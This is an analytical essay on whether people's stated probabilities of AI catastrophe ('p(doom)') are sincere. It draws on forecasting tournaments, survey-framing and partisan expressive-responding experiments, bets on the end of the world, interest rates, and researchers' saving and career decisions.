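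The institute also found that participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgement, but the same result could appear even if nobody had any special insight. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at 30%, and each assumes that everyone agrees with them. When they predict the final medians, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, the first is wrong by no more than two percentage points and the second by at least 27. The first person wins the prize because the typical answer was low, whether or not low answers are correct.

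### Disagreement within each group

Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians did. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) analysed 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. Among forecasters who gave a nonzero answer, one in 20 gave a probability below about one in a million, and one in 20 gave more than about 37%. When both are converted to annual risks, the higher figure is 489,000 times the lower.

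The AI experts also disagreed widely, with estimates from about one in 1,000 to near certainty, apart from two very low answers. If people stated p(doom) mainly to signal membership in a group, we would expect members of that group to give similar numbers, and these experts didn't. But they came from several communities, and signaling membership might only require a number that is high enough.

Seven of the 163 forecasters gave exactly zero, and six of those seven were superforecasters. Grilo called such answers unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely sure that humanity will survive, but supposed that the forecasters meant "astronomically low". The forecasters had spent months on the subject and had no newspaper audience to provoke. Andreessen's 0% is therefore no safer to take literally than theirs, and a zero alone doesn't show that the speaker feels contempt for the question.

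### Asking for odds instead of percentages

The institute also surveyed members of the public and found that they gave very different probabilities depending on how it asked. In the original survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI, between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers.

The researchers then asked the same pool of people a different question. They gave ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants answered in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from all causes fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million. Some accounts mistakenly pair the original 5% with 1 in 30 million, which is the median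 for AI.

| Human extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

These differences would matter a great deal to anyone who used the answers. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction from AI amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of one in 30 million amounts to about 270.

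The researchers changed two things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from using odds and how much from the examples. Most people have heard of million-to-one chances but rarely see percentages below 1%, so a request for a percentage may push them towards whole numbers. The example of one in 10 million may also have suggested that answers of that size were expected. To separate the effects, researchers could give some people the examples as percentages and ask others for odds without examples.

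In a follow-up, the team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger said they might be badly calibrated or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they meant the latter, their answers were sincere, but they were only ranking AI extinction as less likely than anything else on the list. A survey that treats such a number as a credence overstates how precise the respondent's belief was.

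Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for deaths from lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. One case doesn't show that examples usually help, and they may help less with extinction because nobody knows the true probability.

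Karger saw the same difficulty in Lina Khan's p(doom). As he recalled her interview, she said she had to be an optimist and then gave about 15%. She apparently found this number reassuring, though it is five times the AI experts' median for extinction. If the interviewer had mentioned lightning and then asked for odds, she might have expressed the same optimism as one in a million. That wouldn't make her 15% insincere, but "optimistic" would describe her state of mind better than the number did.

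We don't know how far the result extends to people who think about AI for a living. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the estimates greatly. In September 2024 Karger said the institute hadn't yet tried the experiment on either group.

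### The forecasts that time has tested

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reported that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

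Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The institute checked their forecasts against results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

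The experts in the tournament underestimated near-term AI progress. If they had wanted to frighten people about AI, they would have had a motive to exaggerate it. However, accurate forecasts on these questions earned money, so the result doesn't show what the same experts would say when nobody could check.

The experts' advantage on AI didn't carry over to climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which brought them closer to the actual outcome only in AI.

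Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the results can't settle whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth. They do suggest a way to check whether the low figures respond to evidence. A superforecaster who gave a low figure because he expected slow progress should have raised it after 2025. One who expected regulation to keep AI safe could reasonably have kept his figure, but what he wrote in 2022 should include that reason.

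### Eight weeks with committed opponents

Critics of the tournament could say that its participants had too many subjects to cover and never properly engaged with each other's arguments about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to discuss AI alone. Eleven were experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended them. The other 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

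At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said their changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard. The organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, so these medians don't show what experts or superforecasters generally believe. They also cover any existential catastrophe, whereas the tournament figures cover only extinction.

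Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. The stability of the medians suggests that participants weren't inventing answers on the spot, as some survey respondents may do. But participants knew which group they belonged to, and someone who wanted to represent the sceptics well would also have stayed near 0.1%.

The organisers asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. This makes their low figure easier to test than most public statements of p(doom). If METR announced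 such a finding and the sceptics stayed at 0.1%, they would have to explain why they hadn't raised their estimate as they said they would.

Resolving even one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by only about 1.2. The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen later. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

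When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as a huge fall in population or human well-being, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. A typical sceptic could therefore honestly put the risk of AI catastrophe at either 0.12% or 30%, depending on the outcomes and period in question. Someone who heard only the lower figure might think the sceptic trusted AI to remain safe, when he mainly expected the danger to come later.

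Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could reflect sensible deference or a wish to agree with friends. Researchers could separate these motives by telling some participants that their friends had changed their minds and others that equally qualified strangers had. People who cared only about the evidence should respond about as strongly to strangers as to friends.

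## Experiments on insincere answers in political surveys

The sceptics who kept their estimates near 0.1% for eight weeks may have believed them or may have been showing loyalty to their side. Political scientists face the same ambiguity when they survey American voters. A Republican who says that unemployment is rising under a Democratic president may believe it or may be expressing dislike of the president. Researchers call it *expressive responding* when people give survey answers they don't believe in order to show support for a side. To detect it, they pay people for accurate answers or for admitting ignorance, ask them to bet, or give them another way to show support.

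### Paying for accuracy and for admitting ignorance

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions, such as how much the government spent on servicing its debt. They placed each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, with the answers most favourable to each party at opposite ends. In their first experiment, the two parties' average answers were 11.8% of the scale apart. The gap was 5.3% among people who could earn entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate by answering correctly.

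In a second experiment, the gap between the parties' answers was 14.5% when people were not paid and 5.8% when they were paid for correct answers. It fell to 2.8% when they could also earn money by choosing "don't know". Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gulf between the parties "may be more illusory than real".

The last drop in the partisan gap, from 5.8% to 2.8%, is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. People in that group chose "don't know" nearly half the time, and the researchers scored those answers as neutral. If supporters of both parties chose it equally often, regardless of what they would otherwise have answered, the scoring alone would cut a 5.8% gap to about 2.9%. Someone who accepts money to admit ignorance may have been guessing sincerely before. Likewise, an AI researcher who writes 5% in a survey, but would accept a dollar to write "I don't know" instead,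 may be reporting a weakly held opinion rather than an insincere one.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked people about economic conditions and measured how much more often their mistakes favoured their own party than the other one. In one study, paying for correct answers cut this difference from 12.9 percentage points to 8.1. In another, it was 9.9 points without payment, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 when the researchers only asked people to be accurate. But neither payment nor the request reduced the difference when the questions mentioned that George W. Bush had been president at the time. The term "p(doom)" may similarly remind people which side they are on, so payment might change answers to "what's your p(doom)?" less than answers to a question that describes the outcome in neutral words.

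In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman objected that these studies mostly used questions on which the parties hardly disagreed. They cited later work by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar on more divisive subjects, such as climate change and voter fraud, where most gaps between the parties were 30 to 50 points. Payment reduced those gaps by about a third on average, but it didn't reduce the gaps on questions about the origins and dangers of COVID-19.

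### Photographs, rumours and bets

Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, asked a question that hardly anyone could get wrong by mistake. They showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, labelled only "A" and "B", and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's crowd was clearly larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the other photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted. Ross and Levy (2023) found a weaker version of the same pattern.

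If about 3% of any group answers carelessly, roughly 12% of Trump voters gave an answer they could see was false. Some of them may have been joking. *Too humble for words* points out that people sometimes report outrageous beliefs for fun, and that Republicans may do so because they think a survey is designed to make them look stupid. The other 85% gave the correct answer even though it was unflattering to their side. Nobody can run this test on p(doom), because respondents can't see at a glance that any particular figure is false.

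Adam Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, found little insincerity in answers about political rumours. He asked Republicans whether Obama is a Muslim, and Democrats whether the federal government was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. His efforts to encourage sincere answers didn't change how many people endorsed the rumours. But he offered no money for accuracy, and someone determined to show support for a party can easily ignore a request for honesty.

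Trump's claim that he lost the 2020 election through fraud allowed a stronger test, since his supporters used it to predict what would happen by specific dates. For *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (2022), Graham and Yair asked 932 Republicans in November 2020 who would be president on 21 January. Each person then chose between two tickets in a $100 draw, one that could win only if Trump was president that day and one that could win only if Joe Biden was. Although 26.6% predicted Trump, only 20.9% chose his ticket, so about a fifth of those predictions seem to have been insincere. In July 2021, when Trump was rumoured to be returning to office by the end of August, Graham and Yair repeated the test with a $500 draw. This time 14.9% of Republicans predicted his return without money at stake, and 14.5% of a separate group bet on it.

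These tickets show only which outcome a person thinks more likely. A Republican who gave Trump a 30% chance should have taken Biden's ticket, and so should one who gave him no chance. Similar tickets could not distinguish a p(doom) of 1% from one of 40%.

Graham and Yair also tested whether people blamed fraud because they had no other way to express their feelings about Biden's election. They let some people say whether electing Biden was the wrong decision before asking whether fraud had decided the election. Republicans given this outlet were just as likely to blame fraud as other Republicans. The method has had some success on a milder subject. Malka and Adelman describe a study in which Democrats rated people as less attractive if they were Republicans, and this bias halved when the Democrats had another way to express their partisanship.

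Sincere answers can still be uncertain. Of the Republicans who blamed fraud, about half said it had "definitely" decided the election and half said "probably". When the researchers asked again, most of those who had said "definitely" gave the same answer. Asking people for their p(doom) twice would similarly help separate firm beliefs from sincere guesses, which paying respondents does not do.

### Where the evidence stands

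More recent studies differ on how much payment matters. In the first of four experiments in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues asked 462 Americans whether 16 political headlines were true. Payment reduced partisan bias, mostly because people accepted more of the true headlines that favoured the other party.

In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) used claims people were unlikely to have seen before, which they made by summarising 20 findings from academic journals and reversing half of them. Even when each answer could win or lose $1.50, most of the difference between liberals and conservatives remained, and it cost participants an average of $7.20 each. Questions about AI catastrophe are more like these claims than like questions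 about unemployment figures, because people can't check the answer and have to rely on their general view of the world.

Two studies of economic predictions after Trump's return to office reached opposite conclusions. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Matthew Graham asked over 2,800 Americans to predict official statistics before their release. The gap between the parties was 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked for forecasts of inflation over the next year and found that payment removed most of the partisan gap.

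| Study | What people judged | Payment | Fall in the partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, first experiment | Political facts | Entries in a $200 draw | 55% |
| Prior and colleagues, first study | Economic conditions | Money for correct answers | 37% |
| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | News headlines | Up to $1 in total | 31% |
| Stein and colleagues, second study | Unfamiliar research findings | $1.50 won or lost per answer | 22% |
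| Graham, as reported by Dolan | Unreleased economic statistics | $2 bonus | 14%, possibly chance |
| Rholes and Wabitsch | Inflation over the next year | Up to $10, a year later | About 70% |

The choice of question may explain part of the disagreement. In March 2025, unpaid Democrats in Rholes and Wabitsch's study expected inflation of 11.6%, while unpaid Republicans expected prices to fall by 2.1%. Payment could narrow a gap that large considerably. Graham also found that answers about inflation were less stable than answers about economic growth.

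*Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises Graham's 2026 review of 44 studies. On average, attempts to reduce expressive responding shrank the difference between the parties' answers by about 25%, and payment alone shrank it by about a third. Graham found no sign that strong partisans gave more expressive answers than weak ones. This is some evidence against the idea that people give such answers out of loyalty, since strong partisans should then give more of them.

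If p(doom) figures followed the average in Graham's review, a gap between 25% and 0.1% would narrow from about 25 percentage points to about 19. This is only a rough guide, because the studies covered American party politics and their results varied greatly by subject. But it suggests most of the disagreement could still be sincere, even if some p(doom) figures are expressive.

### What a paid answer reveals

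Paying people for correct answers may lead them to reveal a belief they were hiding, or to guess what the experimenter counts as correct. Suppose a safety institute offered money for the "correct" p(doom), with its own staff as judges. A sceptic who believed 1% but knew that the staff were worried might answer 20% to win the prize, in which case the payment would have made his answer less sincere.

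Rathje and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing the money with a short text about the value of accuracy. Belief in true headlines that favoured the other party was 44% among people who read the text, 35% among people who had neither the text nor payment, and 49% among people who were paid. Some of the effect therefore doesn't depend on money. But the researchers also promised feedback on accuracy, which gave people another reason to guess the official answer. Graham and Yair avoided the problem better by asking about future events, because everyone would know who was president on the chosen date.

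Payment may also change a belief instead of revealing one. A Democrat who dislikes the president may think first of bad economic news and sincerely conclude that unemployment is rising. With money at stake, she may also remember that her sister found a job easily. In that case, her unpaid answer was biased but honest, and she might use the same reasoning when she votes.

A small payment can also fail to stop an insincere answer. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) cites evidence that people will give up money to make a political statement. If a gap remains despite a one-dollar payment, some people may value the statement at more than a dollar.

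Malka and Adelman questioned whether paid answers, even if more sincere, are more useful. In Bullock and colleagues' data, unpaid answers matched people's votes better than paid answers did. Malka and Adelman also described an experiment in which everyone could earn money for correct answers. The gap between the parties was about five points when payment depended on a person's own answer, but about 13 when it depended on the answer of the group's majority. This fits Hanson's idea that people care less about accuracy when their own opinion hardly affects the outcome. An unpaid p(doom) could therefore be a good guide to which laws someone would support even if it is a poor guide to what they believe about AI.

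### A test for p(doom)

Nobody could collect a prize after extinction, so a test of p(doom) would have to pay for accurate forecasts of nearer events that bear on it. Researchers could recruit people who are worried about AI and people who aren't, and record each person's p(doom) for the same outcome and date. They could then ask for the probability of several events by the end of 2027, such as METR reporting that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down, or an AI-run cyberattack doing over a billion dollars of damage. Other questions should concern good news, so that a habit of giving high numbers isn't mistaken for alarm.

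Half the participants, chosen at random, would receive a fixed fee, and the other half would earn about the same on average through a proper scoring rule. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would first answer questions about the community they belong to, such as AI safety researchers or start-up founders, while the rest would answer neutral questions. If the figures are credences that don't depend on group loyalty, neither change should matter much. If they express group loyalty, the community questions should widen the gap between the camps among participants on the fixed fee, and scored payment should narrow it. If the community questions widened the gap just as much under scored payment, that would suggest that loyalty affects the beliefs themselves, or that the payment was too small.

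The size of the payment can be calculated in advance. Under one common proper scoring rule, someone who states a probability *p* receives 1 − (1 − *p*)² of the prize if the event happens and 1 − *p*² of it if the event doesn't. If her credence is *q*, stating *p* instead lowers her expected payment by

prize × (*p* − *q*)².

A person who believes 10% but says 40% therefore gives up 9% of the prize. That is 18 cents if the prize is $2, which many people would pay to support their side, and $9 if the prize is $100. A person who believes 1% but says 5% gives up only 16 cents even with a $100 prize. The test would work best on events to which the two camps give very different probabilities, and it would be little help in telling whether someone who says 1% really believes 0.1%.

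Researchers could add three groups to the experiment. They could pay the first group to predict what their own camp will say, much as Rathje and colleagues paid people to identify headlines their party would like. This would show which numbers each camp expects to hear. The second group could say how worried they are and whether they want AI development to slow down before giving a probability, so that they have another way to express those views. The third group could learn in advance that their answers will appear under their names, as is always the case for people whose p(doom) figures reach the newspapers.

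The Forecasting Research Institute has tried part of this design by comparing paid and unpaid forecasters. To test whether stated p(doom) figures are social signals, it would need to combine that comparison with reminders of group membership and run the experiment on people who already have a p(doom).

It would still be difficult to link near-term events to extinction. A worried researcher could sincerely expect nothing alarming by the end of 2027 and still put the probability of doom this century at 30%, so researchers could learn nothing about the 30% from her paid forecasts. Before the test, researchers would have to ask how much each event would change a participant's p(doom), as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its cruxes.

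## Whether bets, savings and careers match the figures

People who state a p(doom) also save for old age, borrow money and choose jobs, and a few have bet on the end of the world. These choices are evidence of what they believe, because someone who expects to die by 2035 has little reason to save for 2060.

### Why an ordinary bet fails

Suppose a sceptic offers a worried researcher a bet on whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. She stakes $10, and he promises her $1,000 if it happens. Even with a p(doom) of 50% she should refuse, because she would lose her $10 if humanity survived and couldn't collect the $1,000 if it didn't. Her refusal is therefore not evidence that her p(doom) is lower than she says. The sceptic's offer isn't evidence of his own p(doom) either, because he would never have to pay, however much he promised. Since winners couldn't collect, the price of a bet on extinction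 in a prediction market should also stay near zero, even if every trader expected to die.

A bet on the end of the world can work if the sceptic pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the danger fanciful, sent Yudkowsky $100. Under their terms (Caplan 2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. He also technically wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to destroy the world.

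Let *p* be Yudkowsky's probability that he will never have to repay. He gets $100 for certain and expects to return $200 × (1 − *p*). Ignoring interest, these are equal when *p* is 50%, so the bet favours him only if he thinks doom by 2030 is more likely than not. But $100 earning 2% a year above inflation would grow to about $129 over the 13 years. The break-even point is then

200 × (1 − *p*) = 129, which gives *p* ≈ 35%.

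It falls quickly as the return rises.

| Return above inflation | What $100 becomes by 2030 | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | about $200 | about 0% |

The last row shows the case Caplan had in mind when he described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. At that rate, he could double his money without the bet. At 2%, he comes out ahead on average as long as his own p(doom) is under 35%. The bet is therefore as consistent with a credence of 30% as with his scorn for the idea.

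These thresholds assume that the loser pays. If Caplan saw a one-in-five chance of not getting his money even if humanity survived, his break-even point would drop from 35% to 19%. A borrower who privately expects to default can also profit with a much lower p(doom) than the terms suggest. One of Caplan's readers thought it mattered less whether the world ended than whether both men would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

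The best-known wager on doom, between Yudkowsky and Caplan, was partly a joke, for a sum too small to matter to either man. In 2016 Yudkowsky had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars each, while Caplan kept winning his, so Yudkowsky thought it would be funny to get Caplan to bet on humanity's survival. He commented that the idea did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

Another reader described an older bet that is more revealing. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligence that wasn't aligned with human values and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to profit only if he thinks the chance of both happening is less than 1%. If he lost, people would still be alive to collect, so accepting the bet without believing the odds could have cost him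 $1,000.

### A bet made to be seen

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who analysed the spread of the tournament's forecasts, made a larger prepaid bet with Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn thought he had about a 50% chance of never having to pay.

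Zach Stein-Perlman, a forum user, objected that Colbourn could have done better by borrowing the money. A loan at 10% interest would have grown to about €14,200 by the end of 2027, and Colbourn wouldn't have had to repay that after extinction either. The loan would have been cheaper than the bet if humanity survived and no worse if it didn't, so no p(doom) could explain preferring the bet. The same goes for Yudkowsky's $100, since anyone with savings can spend them before the end of the world and give up only the interest.

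Colbourn replied that banks had turned him down because his income was irregular, and that loans against his cryptocurrency carried their own risks. But he agreed that "the major motivation is signalling". He wanted to show how serious he was, and would have preferred an opponent who thought the subject was nonsense.

A bet can be evidence of a credence even if the bettor admits it is a signal. Ignoring interest, Colbourn's terms cost nothing on average to someone who gives doom a 50% chance by the deadline, while someone who privately put it at 5% would expect to lose €9,000. The bet therefore costs a sincere person less, much as a degree is easier for Spence's diligent students. However, a rich campaigner might think the publicity worth €9,000. Some commenters also complained that bets made for show make it harder for everyone to learn from bets.

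Larger stakes would help, and Colbourn offered to go up to $250,000, but he struggled to guarantee that he would pay, since he had heard that a contract against his house might not be enforceable. He could lock the money away with a third party, but then he couldn't spend it before the world ended, which was the point of taking it. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a much smaller bet that Colbourn accepted in 2026. Caplan gave him $250 in return for $500 in 2030, adjusted for inflation. Caplan remarked that in nine years none of Yudkowsky's many followers had tried to make the same bet with Caplan.

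Other people have bet on events that would leave people alive to settle the bet. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others will win $240,000 if American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. If it doesn't, they will lose $60,000 to the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. The odds favour MacAskill's side if such growth is more than 20% likely, but they should want better odds than that, because an extra dollar would matter less to them after such a boom.

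Someone can expect explosive growth without expecting doom. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky stands to win $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy by 2044, for better or for worse. He hadn't decided which to expect, so his stake backs a prediction of dramatic change but doesn't show his p(doom).

### What interest rates can reveal

Lenders can't collect after extinction either, so widespread belief in doom should affect interest rates. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to kill everyone within a few decades, they would see less point in saving, and borrowers would have to offer them more interest. Investors who expected AI to make everyone rich would also save less, because they would need the money less later. Yet inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either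 transformative AI is probably further off than that or markets are badly underestimating it. They developed the theory in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

A moderate p(doom) would barely show up in interest rates. If everyone gave extinction a 10% chance within ten years, which is Hubinger's minimum, the chance of surviving each year would be about 98.9%. Lenders would want roughly one extra percentage point of interest a year to compensate for the risk. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a difference that small. At 50% within ten years, they would want about seven extra points, which would be hard to miss. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't share the highest figures, but weak evidence about 10%. We also can't infer from rates whether a researcher who says 50% believes it, because researchers own a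 tiny share of the world's bonds.

In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. In their simplest model, this could mean that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.13 percentage points. The model can't separate the two outcomes because money would be useless in both, since people would either be dead or already have everything.

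The fall could also mean that investors expected slower growth. If it came entirely from doom and bliss, the 15 releases together would have cut the yearly probability of one or the other by about two percentage points. Unless other news kept pushing that probability back up, investors must have started 2023 believing that doom or bliss had at least a 2% chance of happening each year. That seems high, because low interest rates had led Chow and colleagues to doubt that investors expected transformative AI at all.

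Interest rates could be high even if investors didn't fear extinction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled a world in which the people who are richest when transformative AI arrives end up controlling most of its labour. Competition to build wealth before it arrives pushed interest rates to 10–16%, although nobody in the model expected to die. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questioned whether growth from AI would necessarily raise rates, because economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth consists of treatments that add decades to life, for example, people may save more to pay for them, which would push rates down.

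### Who has stopped saving

Nate Soares told a podcast in October 2026 that he doesn't save for retirement and that he thought there was a more than 50% chance "that we don't have a decade". The headline of Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, refers to his old Google account. Former employees generally can't pay into an old employer's account, so it is more telling that he doesn't save elsewhere. He seems to have lived this way since about 2016, when few reporters would have asked about it. This suggests a long-held belief, though his current figure could be newer.

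*他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) is a Chinese version of a Business Insider report on how AI workers were preparing for the future. One researcher, given the false name Henry, saw a roughly 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work, gave a third of his income to AI safety charities and was planning a home-made shelter against engineered diseases, with three years' food, for under $10,000. He wouldn't let the reporter use his real name, so he can't have been hoping to impress readers. The shelter also shows what kind of disaster he feared, because it would be useful only in one that some people survive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had less money each year.

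Reporters look for people like Henry, so his story doesn't show how common such choices are. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* recounts a claim, heard at a London party in 2022, that everyone at one AI alignment organisation paid in the minimum because they doubted they would need a pension. The account is second-hand and from memory, and several people who replied to the post were still paying into their pensions. One suggested that people who work on reducing the risk should think of a pension as a bonus for doing the job well. When Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong in November, in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, both early replies favoured saving. One pointed out that a person with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

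*How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests multiplying what you would otherwise save by the probability that transformative AI won't arrive before you retire. If the rule is applied to doom alone, someone with a 20% p(doom) who would otherwise save $500 a month would save $400, a change that friends and reporters wouldn't notice. Only someone with a very high p(doom) would stop saving altogether, so an ordinary pension is no reason to doubt a p(doom) of 10 or 20%.

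People also stop saving because they are hopeful. Fortune reported that Elon Musk advised against saving for retirement because he expects AI and robots to make everyone rich. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reported that Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon were saving less and taking more expensive holidays, but they expected economic upheaval, not extinction. Donations are easier to interpret, because someone who was sure that AI would make everyone rich would have no reason to donate only to reducing existential risks. One person who replied to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* did so after changing careers to work on AI, though they were still saving for retirement.

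### Resigning, switching and staying

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, forgoing the first shares that employees receive after six, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Nobody has published what those shares would have been worth. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could still profit from the industry. But he truthfully told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

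Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was afraid but poor evidence of how afraid, because someone with a p(doom) of 10% and a strong conscience could have done the same as someone with a p(doom) of 70%. He also gained a huge audience by resigning. Money that arrives in 2035 is worth half as much to someone who thinks he has an even chance of being dead by then, so a pessimist gives up less by resigning than an optimist. But Anthropic was about to go public, and Coxon might have been able to sell his shares within a year or so.

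People who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do. Soares is at least as worried as Coxon, but a day or two before Coxon resigned, Soares suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead. Soares later said he was glad that Coxon had ignored the suggestion.

In July 2026, just after receiving the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. He had already written a paper with Andrew Critch that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone. Nichols (2026) reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* that he believed the best place for safety work was inside a machine learning laboratory.

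Gowers says Tsimerman had two reasons for the move: he was very worried about extinction, and he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. The second reason might have been enough to make him leave. He also only took leave from the University of Toronto, which left him able to return, as Cohen (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*. But the move drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. In September he also founded an institute to bring other mathematicians into safety research, which he needn't have done if he just wanted a new job.

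Hubinger, Amodei and many of their colleagues think AI could kill everyone and still work for a company that builds it. One defence is that a single person changes little. Suppose an engineer has a p(doom) of 20% and thinks her resignation would lower it by one in a million. Her own chance of survival would hardly change, so if she cares mainly about herself, she might as well keep her salary. But if she cares about everyone equally, one in a million of eight billion people is an expected 8,000 lives, and she should resign. The defence therefore can't fully explain why people who say they joined to protect humanity stay.

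They usually argue instead that leaving would make things worse. If the engineer expects a less careful person to replace her, she may think that resigning would raise the risk by one in a million, and then the same 8,000 lives are a reason to stay. Her decision depends on what she believes about her replacement and hardly at all on her p(doom). A large salary also gives her a motive to believe that her replacement would be worse. One way to test her defence is to ask her beforehand what would make her leave, such as her employer abandoning a safety rule, and then see whether she leaves if it happens.

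### "They don't act on it, so they don't believe it"

The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity in about ten years. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes Bloom's account of asking him afterwards whether he saved for retirement or his children's education. The professor avoided the question, and Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived. Caplan similarly says he has never met a "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and he thinks doomers obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

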